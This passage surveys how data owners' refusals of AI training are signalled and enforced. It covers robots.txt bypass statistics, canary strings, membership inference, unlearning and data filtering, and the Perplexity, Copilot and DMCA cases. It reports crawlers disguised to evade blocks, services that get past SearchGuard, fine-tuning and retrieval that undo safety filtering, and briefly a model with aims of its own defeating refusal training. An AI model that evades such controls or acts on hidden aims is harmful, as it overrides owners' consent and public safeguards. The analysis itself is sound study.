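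Bouchaud and Ramaciotti looked for such a shift in FineWeb, a large text dataset derived from Common Crawl. Between a 2020 release and a 2025 release, the share of text from outlets with high factual ratings fell from 0.46% to 0.26%. Hyperpartisan content on the right rose from 19.3% to 24.8%, and on the left from 18.9% to 22.4%. (These percentages must have a narrower base than the first pair, probably news text.)

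The refusals may have contributed, but the comparison can't show how much, because both the web and Common Crawl's choice of pages changed over those five years, and most of the refusals date from the last two. Quality did not decline overall. The share of FineWeb that an automated grader judged educational rose from an average of 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% afterwards.

A developer can compensate by buying licences from reputable publishers or by giving their remaining text more weight. But if the refusals do make free data worse, they put developers who comply at a disadvantage to those who don't. A preference signal cannot correct this, because developers can ignore it without penalty.

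### How often bots ignore refusals

The most widely quoted figures on how often AI bots ignore robots.txt come from TollBit, a company that sells publishers traffic analytics and a paywall for bots. It counts requests from AI bots to addresses that robots.txt disallows. TollBit's *State of the Bots* (2025) reports that these rose from 3.3% of AI bot requests in the last quarter of 2024 to 13.26% in the second quarter of 2025. Digiday reports TollBit's figure for the last quarter of 2025 as 30%. TechRadar's *AI bot web traffic is closing in on human usage, experts warn* gives 42% for ChatGPT-User, the page fetcher that OpenAI exempts from robots.txt.

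The bypass rate could have risen even if no operator became less willing to comply. TollBit counts a request as a bypass even if the operator has announced that robots.txt doesn't apply to its fetcher. TechRadar reports that visits from bots that retrieve pages for AI answers rose by about a third between the second and fourth quarters of 2025, while training crawls fell by about 15%. If page fetchers ignore robots.txt more often than training crawlers do, this shift alone would raise the overall bypass rate.

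The bypass rate also depends on how many pages sites disallow. A bot that never reads robots.txt and picks pages at random will have a bypass rate of 10% when sites disallow 10% of their pages and 30% when they disallow 30%, even though its behaviour hasn't changed. TollBit's percentages are therefore better evidence that disallowing pages often fails to keep bots out than that bots are becoming less compliant.

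TollBit's *State of the Bots* (2026) covers the first half of 2026. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT's Fetch Bot*, about 15% of the AI page fetchers that TollBit identified on European sites reached disallowed addresses. This figure is a share of fetchers rather than of requests, so it doesn't show an improvement on the 30%.

Digiday's *European publishers are getting hit harder by AI bot scraping, report finds* describes a large regional difference among the 3,906 publishers in the same report. At the median European site, bots ignored robots.txt nearly three times as often as at the median North American site and scraped four times as much. But only 456 of the publishers were European, and neither Cloudflare nor the security company DataDome sees a consistent regional gap in scraping in its own data. DataDome found enormous variation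 between individual publishers, so the result may depend on which publishers are TollBit's customers.

ScalePost sells publishers information about their visibility to AI systems. Abu-Fadel reports that it found crawlers from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI made about a billion requests to more than 50 publisher properties in 30 days, and that only 0.15% of these requests were for robots.txt. At first sight, this suggests that the crawlers hardly ever check the rules.

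A crawler is allowed to reuse one copy of a site's robots.txt file for up to 24 hours, and PPC Land (2026) reports that OpenAI may take about that long to register a change. A crawler that read the file once a day and then fetched 100,000 permitted pages would comply fully, even though only about 0.001% of its requests would be for robots.txt.

By that standard, 0.15% is quite high. It amounts to 1.5 million reads of robots.txt in a month, or about 1,000 per property per day if spread evenly over 50 properties. The average could still include one crawler that never reads the file and another that reads it constantly. A crawler can also read the file and then ignore it, as ByteDance's did in Liu and colleagues' tests.

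To measure how often crawlers ignore websites' rules, ScalePost would have to compare each crawler's page requests with the rules in force at the time. TollBit's method comes closer to doing this. Both companies benefit when publishers worry about AI bots, and neither used a random sample of websites. Their counts also leave out scrapers that pose as human visitors, so the true number of unwanted visits is probably higher.

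### Metadata that disappears before the crawl

A usage condition embedded in a picture file is supposed to stay with the picture, but few news photographs on the web have any embedded metadata. IPTC's *About Metawatch* describes a monthly check of the lead photographs on news publishers' recent articles. In September 2026, 89.3% of the photographs had no embedded metadata, and only 7.7% had a credit or copyright notice. IPTC's *Metawatch* (2026) reports that in the November check, 0.54% of 7,350 images had signed C2PA records.

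The IPTC usually can't tell whether the metadata was removed or never existed. Publishers' software often strips it, as do the delivery networks that resize their pictures. The flood photographer's refusal could therefore disappear on the newspaper's own website, before any AI company is involved.

Publishers can fix missing image metadata. USA Today had credit information on none of its images in a 2019 study and on 95% of its lead photographs in 2026. But across four runs of the IPTC's check in 2026, nine publishers that had no metadata added some, while 18 that had some lost all of it.

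### What an image dataset kept

In *How Do Data Owners Say No?*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of owners' wishes in CommonPool, a public dataset of 12.8 billion image-caption pairs that people had downloaded more than two million times by July 2025. They used smaller official versions of the dataset and only samples with English captions. For terms of service and robots.txt, they examined the 50 web domains that supplied the most images, which account for about 45% of the samples.

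| Where they looked | What they found |
|---|---|
| Caption | Copyright notice in 0.21% of samples |
| Text visible in the image | Copyright notice in 0.08% |
| Metadata in the image file | Copyright field filled in for 2.28% |
| Watermarks | Present in 11.1% of 955 images checked by hand |
| Terms of service, top 50 domains | 60% of samples came from domains that prohibit scraping |
| robots.txt, top 50 domains | GPTBot barred from the whole server for about 48% of samples with rules to check |

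Few samples fall in more than one of the first three rows. Together the rows cover 2.55% of the samples, almost exactly the sum of their separate figures. That share suggests about 122 million images in the full dataset. A developer who filtered by only one of these signs would miss nearly all the images marked in the other two ways.

Watermarks are more common but hard to detect automatically. The best of four detectors found 59% of the watermarked images, and about half of the images it flagged had no watermark. LAION-5B, an older dataset of the same kind, comes with a watermark score for each image. At the usual threshold, this score identified 51% of the watermarked images, and 66% of the images it flagged had no watermark.

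Not all of these findings are refusals of AI training. A copyright notice claims ownership but doesn't mention training, and a watermark may only advertise the photographer's name. Lee and colleagues did not search for the IPTC's "Data Mining" field or for C2PA records, which can contain an explicit refusal. The terms of service are also uncertain evidence, because many images sit on storage or delivery networks such as Amazon's, whose terms may differ from those of the site that displays the picture.

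### What the pipeline dropped

CommonPool's builders started from pages that Common Crawl had archived. They extracted each image's address and caption but ignored the address of the page it appeared on. Then they downloaded the images, filtered them lightly, and published the image addresses and captions with some metadata. Anyone who uses the dataset has to download the images again.

Without the page address, a user cannot look up the terms or robots.txt of the site where the picture appeared. If the newspaper in the flood example stores its pictures on a content delivery network, a CommonPool user would see only the network's address and couldn't trace the picture back to the newspaper to find its refusal. Lee and colleagues recommend publishing the page address with every sample, which would be an easy improvement.

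The rules on the image servers offer little protection either. The usual downloading tool doesn't identify itself as GPTBot or any other AI crawler by default, so rules that name those crawlers don't apply to it. Only general rules do, and of the samples whose server had a general rule, 3.9% came from servers that barred everyone. A user could therefore download most of these images without violating the literal terms of robots.txt, even where the owner had tried to keep AI companies out. A signal that specifies a use instead of a crawler, such as the shared training token, would close this gap for any user who chose to read it.

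Common Crawl says that it respects robots.txt, yet about 314,000 of the samples came from servers that barred its crawler entirely. Lee and colleagues suspect that the owners added these rules after Common Crawl had archived their pages. Alternatively, Common Crawl may never have checked the rules on the separate servers that held the images, because it needed to visit only the pages that displayed them.

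Distributing addresses instead of images leaves owners one form of control. Each new download sends a request to the image's server, which can refuse it, and later users cannot download an image from that address once its owner has deleted it. In the version of CommonPool with 128 million samples, about 23% of the images were no longer available when the researchers tried to download them, though broken links probably explain many of these. Deleting or blocking an image does not affect copies that earlier users made.

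Text datasets usually contain the text itself, so an owner who refuses later cannot control the copies already in them. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti sampled FineWeb-Edu, the part of FineWeb selected for educational value. More than 20% of the text collected before 2024 came from domains that, by August 2025, barred Common Crawl from the same pages. FineWeb-Edu, unlike CommonPool, records the exact page address and collection date of every text, so a developer who wanted to respect the later refusals could look up each page's current rules and remove those texts before training. According to Abu-Fadel, Paul Bannister of the media company Raptive noted that the four companies supporting the shared training token have not promised to avoid sources such as Common Crawl.

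## Evidence from trained models

When a copyright owner's refusal to allow AI training appears on a website but is missing from the dataset, the owner may want to know whether a developer trained on the work anyway, and whether anything can still be done about it. Most AI companies keep their training data secret, so outsiders can usually examine only the finished model.

### Canary strings

Some authors prepare for this in advance with a canary string, a unique code placed in a document that should stay out of training data. The best-known example comes from BIG-bench, a collection of test questions for language models published in 2022. If developers train a model on the questions, its score may reflect memory instead of ability, so the creators put a long hexadecimal string in the test files that developers can use to filter them out of training data. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*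 describes how other benchmarks then added their own canary strings, often including the original one in them so that a filter for BIG-bench would catch their files too.

A canary string is a preference signal placed in the text itself, so copies of the text can carry it, and it can reveal that a developer didn't filter out documents containing it. A random string of 32 hexadecimal digits has about 3 × 10^38 possible values. A model that reproduces one without searching the web cannot have produced it by chance, so at least one document with the string must have been in its training data.

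GPT-4, Claude Opus 3, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and the later Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 all reproduced the BIG-bench string. Their developers evidently did not remove every document containing it from the training data. This doesn't prove that they trained the models on the test questions, because the string also appears in blog posts and discussions about AI testing.

Google deliberately doesn't filter by canary string. A commenter on the post with direct knowledge of Gemini explains that Google looks for the benchmark questions themselves, which also catches copies without the string. The post's author objects that this misses any benchmark Google didn't think of. The commenter would prefer to use both methods. Anthropic's case is more puzzling, because its public statements often imply that it does filter by canary string.

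A model's failure to reproduce a string proves very little about whether it was trained on the document containing that string. The model may not have memorised the string, or the developer may have deleted it and kept the rest of the document. For example, if a newspaper put a code in every article, a developer could remove it with one search-and-replace and still train on the articles.

### Membership inference

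Membership inference looks for traces of a particular text in a model's behaviour, without needing a code in the text. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its loss on a text is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next. Training lowers the loss on the training texts, so an unusually low loss on a text is some evidence that the model was trained on it.

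It is hard to decide what counts as an unusually low loss. A weather report full of stock phrases will have a low loss even if no developer trained on it, and an original poem may have a high loss even after training. Researchers therefore compare the loss with the model's loss on similar texts from outside the training data and, if they can, with the loss of a second model, called a reference model, on the same text.

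Researchers often report a method's accuracy as its AUC, the probability that it scores a random training text higher than a random text from outside the training data. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Anyone making an accusation also needs to avoid false alarms, so researchers measure the share of training texts the method catches when it wrongly flags only 1% of the others.

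Some early results looked impressive because the tests were flawed. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) discusses a test that used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as training texts and articles from after 2023 as unseen ones. The wording of the two groups differed enough that a simple word-counting program could tell them apart without access to any model. It caught 94.7% of the older articles at a false-alarm rate of 5%, far better than the best method that examined a model.

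Wang and colleagues ran a cleaner test on open models whose developers had published the training data in order, along with copies of each model saved during training. For each saved copy, they compared texts it had already been trained on with texts that came later in the order. The developers had shuffled the data, so the two groups did not otherwise differ. On five Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, six published methods had AUCs between 0.487 and 0.513, and none was significantly better than chance.

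In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on a document leaves no trace or these methods fail to find it. They repeated a 50-billion-token stage of the training of OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. From each of 7,814 pairs of similar documents, they randomly chose one to insert into the training data. They compared the result with the institute's own model, which had the same training data in the same order except for the passages that the inserted documents replaced. This is a closer comparison than any real investigator would have.

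The main results concern 4,832 pairs of documents that were new to the model, with one of each pair inserted once into the training data. Training on a document left a faint trace, making the document's tokens about 2% more probable on average. The basic comparison with the reference model had an AUC of 0.767, but detected only 3.8% of the training documents at a 1% false-alarm rate. A refined version with a separate threshold for each type of source detected 31.4%. Without a reference model, the AUC stayed within 0.07 of chance.

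A positive result from the basic method is correct 79% of the time if half of the articles tested are in the training data, but 30% of the time if only one in ten is.

### Why single documents are hard to prove

Training on one document has a small effect compared with the natural variation between documents, and related documents can produce a similar effect. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, scientific papers that they never inserted still became about 4% more probable, apparently because they had inserted other papers from the same source. Inserting a paper added only about 2%. Similarly, other newspapers' reports of the flood could lower a model's loss on an article that its developer never used.

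The trace also fades as training continues. Documents inserted in roughly the first sixth of the stage kept at most 21% of their peak effect by the end.

Repetition makes detection easier. The effect grew almost in proportion to the number of times Banaei and colleagues inserted a paper, and the method began to catch most papers somewhere between four and eight repetitions. A widely syndicated article is therefore easier to detect than one that appears only on the newspaper's own site. But a positive result doesn't show which copy the developer used, so if the newspaper refused training and a syndication partner allowed it, the result can't show that anyone ignored the refusal.

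Training on a collection is much easier to detect than training on a single document, because many small effects add up. A statistical test at the usual 5% significance level needed 13 matched pairs for an 80% chance of detecting training. It needed 14 when the reference was another official run with the same data in a different order, and 87 when it was the published model from just before this stage. A newspaper with thousands of articles therefore has a far better chance of detecting training than a freelancer with one.

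The newspaper would still need the model's token probabilities, a closely related reference model, and comparable articles that are not in the training data. It could prepare the articles by keeping a random selection off the web, but the other two depend on what the AI company makes available. Wang and colleagues mention stronger attacks that work even on data from a model's main training phase, but these require an investigator to train many reference models, which is extremely expensive.

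Banaei and colleagues studied one fairly small model. Larger models tend to memorise more, so the study's figures may understate how much of a document remains detectable in the largest models.

### Removing data from a finished model

A developer cannot remove a document from a trained model the way a hospital deletes a patient's record from a database, by finding it and erasing it, because all the documents have shaped the same parameters. This is also why restrictions combine in training. The developer cannot simply subtract the changes a document caused, because all later changes were calculated from the model those changes produced.

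The developer can retrain the model without the document, but this is very expensive, and doing it for every withdrawn article would be impractical. Training the larger version of Apertus, a Swiss open model, took 15 trillion tokens and up to 4,096 graphics processors.

Machine unlearning aims to get the same result with less computation by modifying the finished model. Many methods train the model further so that it performs badly on the unwanted material and normally on everything else. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier work and reports that a few hundred steps of further training, or fewer, could undo such changes. It also describes side effects and difficulties in evaluating the results.

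Their own experiments included circuit breaking, a leading method that scrambles a model's internal processing of an unwanted topic. The protection quickly wore off when they trained the model on ordinary Wikipedia text unrelated to the topic. Apparently the method had blocked access to the knowledge without removing it.

Even permanent blocking might not satisfy the newspaper, because a model that no longer quotes its articles may still write better for having trained on them. Wang and colleagues suggest that membership inference could be used to evaluate unlearning. But a test that can't reliably show that an article was in the training data can't be relied on to show that its influence is gone, which also limits what a court can usefully order.

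The usual training that turns a raw model into an assistant doesn't remove the traces either. Banaei and colleagues put both their models through the institute's full procedure, and 89% of the average effect remained.

### Models with removable parts

If developers keep data from different owners in separate parts of a model, they can remove it later. In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) built such a model as a mixture of experts. Each layer contains several alternative modules, called experts, and a router sends each token to some of them.

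Each data owner receives a model trained on public data and adds an expert that starts as a copy of the public one. The owner trains only this new expert and its entry in the router. Because every expert learns to work with the same public model, the developer can later combine them. The owners give the developer their experts but never their data. If an owner withdraws, the developer removes that owner's expert and its router entry, and no other expert contains anything learned from the withdrawn data.

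Shi and colleagues compared the design with ordinary training on public text, mathematics, code and educational text. These are average scores on 24 tasks:

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Public data only | 36.9 |
| FlexOlmo | 47.8 |
| Ordinary mixture of experts, same computing budget, half the data | 46.3 |
| Ordinary mixture of experts, all the data, twice the computing budget | 51.5 |

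Keeping the data separate lowered the score by 3.7 points compared with unrestricted training on all of it, though some of that difference may come from the larger computing budget. Running the model also takes more computation. A version with three experts needed 2.5 times as much per token as an ordinary model of the same basic size.

In a larger version with eight experts, Shi and colleagues removed the one trained on news. The model got worse at writing news, while its performance on unrelated tasks barely changed.

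The newspaper would probably need to share an expert with other publishers, because each expert was trained on 50 billion tokens, far more than one newspaper's archive is likely to contain. If one publisher then left, the developer would have to drop the others' articles too or retrain the shared expert. Removing the expert also wouldn't affect copies of the newspaper's articles in the public data.

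An expert can also leak some of its training data. Shi and colleagues gave their models the openings of 10,000 documents from the mathematics dataset and tried to get the models to produce the rest. They recovered 1.6% of the documents from the mathematics expert alone and 0.7% from FlexOlmo. They also recovered 0.1% from a model that had never trained on this data, because some openings have an obvious continuation. For sensitive data, they recommend additional privacy protection during training.

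With FlexOlmo, whoever runs the model can honour a data owner's withdrawal completely, but can also choose not to, unless the owner runs the expert trained on that data or holds a key that the model needs.

### What it costs to leave refused sites out

If developers leave refused documents out of training, they don't have to remove them from the model later. Developers often argue that they need as much data as possible, so it matters how much worse the model becomes without those documents.

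Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, trained two models with 1.5 billion parameters each. They trained one on all of FineWeb-Edu, a dataset of educational web pages. For the other, they removed all pages from sites whose robots.txt barred AI crawlers in January 2025, even if the site had allowed crawling when Common Crawl collected the page. This reduced the number of tokens by 8%.

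On ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the model trained without the refused sites averaged 42.8 and the unrestricted one 42.5. The lead comes entirely from one test, Winogrande, where the scores were 57.5 and 52.2. Without that test, the unrestricted model would lead by about 0.3 points, and either difference is too small to matter.

Both models trained on 100 billion tokens, so the filtered model used other pages in place of the missing ones. The experiment therefore measures the effect of training on different data, but not on less data. A developer who has already used nearly all the good text available could not replace the lost 8% so easily. Fan and colleagues also leave open whether the result would hold for larger models.

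They then removed 1,158 news publishers from the filtered dataset, whether or not those publishers had refused. This removed another 4% or so of the tokens, and the average score was 42.6. Tests of political claims and of facts that change over time showed no decline.

One reason is that other sites had republished the news. In the full dataset, 0.354% of documents shared a passage of 50 consecutive words or word pieces with pages from the New York Times site. Removing every site that had refused lowered the figure only to 0.267%, so much of the newspaper's text remained.

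The filter did make the model worse at recalling facts from tables and lists and at rejecting false statements designed to mislead it. It also reduced the model's medical knowledge. In a longer experiment, Fan and colleagues added the refused medical sites back for the last stage of training. After 1.7 trillion tokens, the score on a test of biomedical research questions rose from 61.4 to 63.0, and the score on a test of health and science claims rose from 44.5 to 46.9. Neither increase was clear after 100 billion tokens.

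These results weaken the argument that developers can't respect refusals without making their models much worse, at least for general-purpose models and the refusals in force in early 2025. They also weaken publishers' bargaining position. If a model performs almost as well without news articles, its developer has little reason to pay for a licence to train on them, though it may still pay for access to today's articles.

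### Apertus

Researchers at the Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre applied the same method to a much larger model, Apertus. They released versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters in September 2025. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes the training.

They selected the million English and the million non-English domains that contributed the most text to two large web datasets. They downloaded each site's robots.txt in January 2025, and if it barred the AI crawlers on their list, they deleted all text collected from that site since 2013. This removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the tokens in other languages.

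The filter used by Hernández-Cano and colleagues went well beyond what the robots.txt standard requires, but it treated a missing or unreachable file as permission, so owners of sites that had shut down could no longer refuse. It also did not check small sites outside the two lists, such as those of many individual artists.

The researchers also tried to stop the model from reciting its training data. They left about 2% of the tokens out of the loss calculation, so the model never learned to predict those tokens and tended to diverge from memorised passages. This suppressed word-for-word recall even of texts that had appeared 128 times. The method helps prevent copying, but the model still learns from the texts, so it doesn't help an owner who objects to training itself.

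In the developers' own comparison of models before assistant training, Apertus did well on general language tests but less well on factual knowledge:

| Model | General language | Factual knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | 67.5 | 58.9 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 67.7 | 62.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.3 | 66.7 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 69.8 | 72.5 |

The gap in factual knowledge can't be attributed to the refusals alone. The models differ in design and training, and about 40% of Apertus's training data was in languages other than English. To isolate the effect of the refusals, someone would have to train a second Apertus on the unfiltered data.

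A year later, Ibrahim (2026) reported in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* that Apertus had been downloaded more than four million times, but that weaknesses on key tasks made it less competitive. The model card for the next version, *Apertus v1.5 8B*, includes a promise to respect refusals, even retroactively, "where possible".

One obstacle is that the new version builds on the old one. According to Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland*, the developers trained the smaller of the original models on 4 trillion more tokens and the larger on 2 trillion more. If a site first refused training in March 2025, the developers could leave it out of the additional data, but its older pages may already have shaped the original models' parameters.

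### Keeping hazardous knowledge out

Some conditions on training data are meant to protect the public rather than the data's owner. For instance, a developer might exclude certain biological research so that nobody can use the model to cause harm. Authors rarely label such documents, so the developer has to find them.

O'Brien and colleagues tested this on models with 6.9 billion parameters, which they trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They first searched every document for a list of technical terms and kept those that contained fewer than two of them, which were more than 90% of the documents. In the two-stage version of the filter, a small language model then selected which of the other documents to remove. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

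The filtered models did much worse on questions about the hazardous topic. When they could not compare possible answers, they did no better than chance. O'Brien and colleagues found no decline in unrelated abilities.

When Fan and colleagues removed the news sites, their model still learned the news from other pages because they had filtered by source. O'Brien and colleagues filtered by subject, regardless of source, and their model largely lacked the knowledge they had filtered out.

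A model can't recall a fact it never learned, whether it is trying to help, to deceive or to obey a criminal. Refusal training, by contrast, can fail if a user finds the right wording or if the model has aims of its own. A more capable model might still work out some of the missing facts from general science, and tests on small models that answer short questions can't show how often this would happen.

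Someone with a copy of the model can also teach it the missing material. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of text on the filtered subject, over ten times as much as models protected only by methods applied after training. But 300 million tokens is less than 0.1% of what the models originally trained on, and an attacker with more data and computing power could presumably teach them more.

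Retrieval is an easier way around the limit. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer into the model's input, the filtered models used it about as well as any other model. An AI agent with a search tool could find such passages itself if they were online. Adding circuit breaking made the models worse at using the passages, but no combination of defences withstood further training and retrieval together.

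Filtering therefore has to be combined with control over what the model can retrieve and who can train it further. A company that runs the model on its own computers can control both. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such a company could keep sensitive material in a separate database and let the model retrieve from it only for trusted users. Once a developer has published a model's parameters, nobody can enforce that restriction.

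### Graded levels for biological data

A filter protects only the models whose developers use it. To keep hazardous data from developers who don't, the data's custodians have to restrict access. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels for pathogen data. A dataset's level would depend on how much it could help an AI model acquire dangerous abilities, and each level would have its own technical restrictions.

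Lawfare, which interviewed two of the proposal's authors, numbers the levels from 0 to 4 and says that classifying data by capability instead of by pathogen is a challenge. A list of pathogens is easy to check, but classifying by capability requires someone to predict what a future model could learn from a dataset.

*Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), a related article in *Science*, brought the idea to a wider audience. *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (Axios, 2026) reports that more than 100 researchers have endorsed a framework that would treat some biological data like sensitive health records and leave most of it open. *Bioinfohazards* (The Cognitive Revolution) puts the restricted share at about 1%. It also describes work on the Evo and ESM families of biology models, where leaving data such as the genetic sequences of viruses that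 infect humans out of training greatly reduced performance on dangerous tasks but preserved useful abilities.

These restrictions could stop even an unwilling developer, but they would have much less effect on data that is already public. Axios points out that nobody can recall high-risk data once it has reached the open web. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* therefore outlines separate rules for newly created data.

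Restricting new data could slow research on a new disease, which depends on sharing data quickly. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) praises the proposal but asks how it would have worked in the first days of that outbreak. Custodians would need a fast way to release restricted data in an emergency, and they could not take the data back afterwards.

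## Incidents and court rulings

An owner who suspects that someone has broken a usage condition needs evidence and then a remedy. Since 2025, a software fault at Microsoft and a series of lawsuits have tested how much evidence and what remedies owners can get.

### Copilot and the confidential emails

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions from their company's emails and documents. Companies can give each email or document a sensitivity label, such as "Confidential", which stays with it as metadata. The label can trigger encryption, but often it has no effect until other software acts on it. Companies can make software act on it with a data loss prevention policy, a rule about what may happen to items with a given label. Some use such a policy to keep labelled emails out of Copilot.

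In January 2026, Microsoft's Copilot was summarising confidential emails despite restrictions meant to prevent this. Telkom University's *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* dates the first customer reports to 21 January and quotes Microsoft's advisory of 3 February, which attributes the fault to a "code issue" affecting the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Inboxes were unaffected, but TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* notes that a sent message often contains the incoming emails it replies to. Microsoft fixed the fault with a configuration update, according to CPO Magazine's *Bug in Copilot AI Tool Creates Summaries of Confidential Emails*.

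The customers had set their labels and policies correctly, but the enforcement point missed two folders and so did not provide complete mediation. The language model was not the cause of the failure, because it only summarised what other software should have withheld. A check outside the model still depends on the code that performs it, and here that code ran on Microsoft's computers, where customers could not inspect or repair it.

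The harm was probably limited, since people's Sent and Drafts folders mostly contain emails they wrote themselves. The fault was also easy to notice, because the summaries appeared on employees' screens. If Copilot had used the emails invisibly, such as to rank search results, the fault might have gone on much longer. Unlike most website owners, the customers were also dealing with a company that sells the labels as a feature and wanted them to work.

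### Cloudflare's accusation against Perplexity

Perplexity runs a search service that writes answers from web pages. In August 2025, Cloudflare accused it of disguising its crawling. Some of Cloudflare's customers had barred Perplexity's crawlers in robots.txt and blocked them on their servers, but complained that Perplexity was still reading their sites.

Cloudflare registered several new domains that no search engine had indexed, barred all bots from them, and asked Perplexity questions about them. Perplexity answered with details from the pages. Cloudflare concluded that when a site blocked Perplexity's declared crawlers, Perplexity sent others that looked like ordinary browsers and came from changing networks. It estimated that these undeclared crawlers made 3 to 6 million requests a day, on top of 20 to 25 million from the declared ones. In the same test, OpenAI's ChatGPT-User, which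 still followed robots.txt at the time, read the file and stopped crawling.

Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had wrongly attributed another company's traffic to it. It said the requests came from BrowserBase, which rents automated browsers to many customers, and that Perplexity's share was under 45,000 a day. It also argued that its software fetches pages only when a user asks a question and does not keep them for training, and so resembles a browser more than a crawler.

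If Perplexity is right about BrowserBase, Cloudflare's traffic estimate is far too high. Perplexity's answers about the new domains are stronger evidence, because they show that somebody fetched those pages on its behalf. Perplexity comes close to conceding this in its second argument, which defends such fetches. That argument, like OpenAI's for ChatGPT-User, is weaker where a site owner has refused the service by name.

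Without needing a court ruling, Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and added rules to block the disputed traffic, which helped the websites that use Cloudflare. Cloudflare sells bot blocking, so it had a commercial interest in accusing Perplexity.

### "Keep off the grass"

Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids circumventing a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. Ziff Davis, which publishes Mashable, CNET and IGN, argued that robots.txt is such a measure and that OpenAI had circumvented it by letting its crawler, GPTBot, ignore the file.

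Judge Sidney Stein, of the federal district court in Manhattan, dismissed this claim on 15 December 2025. Under the statute, a measure controls access if visitors ordinarily have to apply some information or process, such as a password, with the copyright owner's authority, to get in. A crawler can open a page without doing anything about robots.txt. *Are Robots.txt Instructions Legally Binding*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes Stein comparing the file to a "keep off the grass" sign. Stein added that disregarding an instruction isn't circumvention.

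Ziff Davis asked to amend its complaint to add allegations that OpenAI had encouraged website owners to rely on robots.txt, had found that compliance hindered its work, and had then deliberately reconfigured GPTBot to bypass the file. Stein (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*, assumed these allegations were true but refused the amendment three days after the first ruling. He reasoned that robots.txt stops a crawler only if the crawler's creator has chosen to make it comply, and that the file remains a request even if every reputable company honours it. Under this statute, a website owner therefore has no stronger claim against a company that deliberately bypasses robots.txt than against one that never read it.

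The ruling interprets only one section of one law. Eric Goldman, a law professor, notes on his blog that it leaves open whether ignoring robots.txt could count as trespass on a server, though he expects scrapers to cite the ruling in their defence. There is little other case law on robots.txt. Goldman's search of a legal database found 17 cases that mention robots.txt or robot exclusion headers.

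Some of Ziff Davis's other claims survived, including one for removing copyright management information, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein rejects Ziff Davis DMCA claim based on OpenAI's alleged circumvention* (2025). The DMCA's definition of that information covers the terms for using a work as well as the author's name. A developer that strips "Prohibited for AI/ML training" from the flood picture might therefore be liable under the DMCA, even though one that ignores robots.txt is not. But the photographer would have to prove that the developer removed the field intentionally and knew or had reason to know that this would enable or conceal an infringement. That would be hard to prove if the developer used an image-resizing program that discards all metadata by default.

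### A barrier that tells people from programs

A website that tests its visitors is in a stronger legal position. In October 2025, Reddit sued Perplexity and several scraping companies, including SerpApi, over Reddit posts that appear in Google's search results. Google protects those results with SearchGuard, which tests whether visitors are human. Reddit alleges that SerpApi sells a way to get past SearchGuard and that Perplexity used it to gather material for its answers.

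In *Reddit v. SerpApi*, the defendants argued that a barrier cannot "control access" to a page that anyone may read. On 31 July 2026, a federal court in New York rejected this argument and let most of the DMCA claims proceed. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) quotes the court's comparison with a door that uses facial recognition to admit only residents. An owner can thus leave a page open to human readers and still have legal protection against programs, provided that a barrier checks who is visiting.

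In its complaint, Reddit (2025) describes catching Perplexity with the digital equivalent of "marked bills". Reddit says it created a post that only Google's search engine could reach, and that Perplexity's service reproduced its contents within hours. Chen and colleagues' planted codes work on the same principle. The method works well for detecting the use of data in answers, which anyone can request, but much less well for detecting its use in training.

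The court dismissed a separate claim under the part of the DMCA that protects restrictions on copying. SearchGuard doesn't qualify because it controls who gets the content but not what they do with it afterwards. The statute therefore separates access from use, much as computer scientists do, and Reddit won only on access.

Google had less success when it sued SerpApi itself over the same barrier, SearchGuard. A California court dismissed the case in July 2026. PPC Land's *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy* explains that the court permanently dismissed the part about search results containing nothing copyrighted, because a barrier around those cannot be guarding a copyrighted work. The court dismissed the rest because Google had not alleged that the copyright owners authorised SearchGuard. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Lawsuit Against SerpApi Over Scraping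 Search Results Dismissed* reports that the judge gave Google 21 days to try again.

Reddit avoided this problem because its licence with Google restricts how Google may use the posts and requires Google to protect them. internetcases' *Reddit DMCA anticircumvention decision strengthens the value of structured data licensing* presents this as a lesson for anyone who licenses data. The flood photographer, for example, could add a term to the newspaper's licence allowing it to use technical barriers on the photographer's behalf. Both rulings decided only whether the complaints could proceed, so Reddit still has to prove its allegations.

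### Reddit's contract with Anthropic

Owners can also put a condition in a contract. In 2025, Reddit sued Anthropic in a California state court, alleging that Anthropic had scraped posts with bots and trained its Claude models on them. Reddit's user agreement allows bots onto the site but forbids scraping, and Anthropic's lawyer agreed with that reading at a hearing (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*). The lawsuit makes five claims, including breach of contract, trespass on Reddit's servers and unfair competition.

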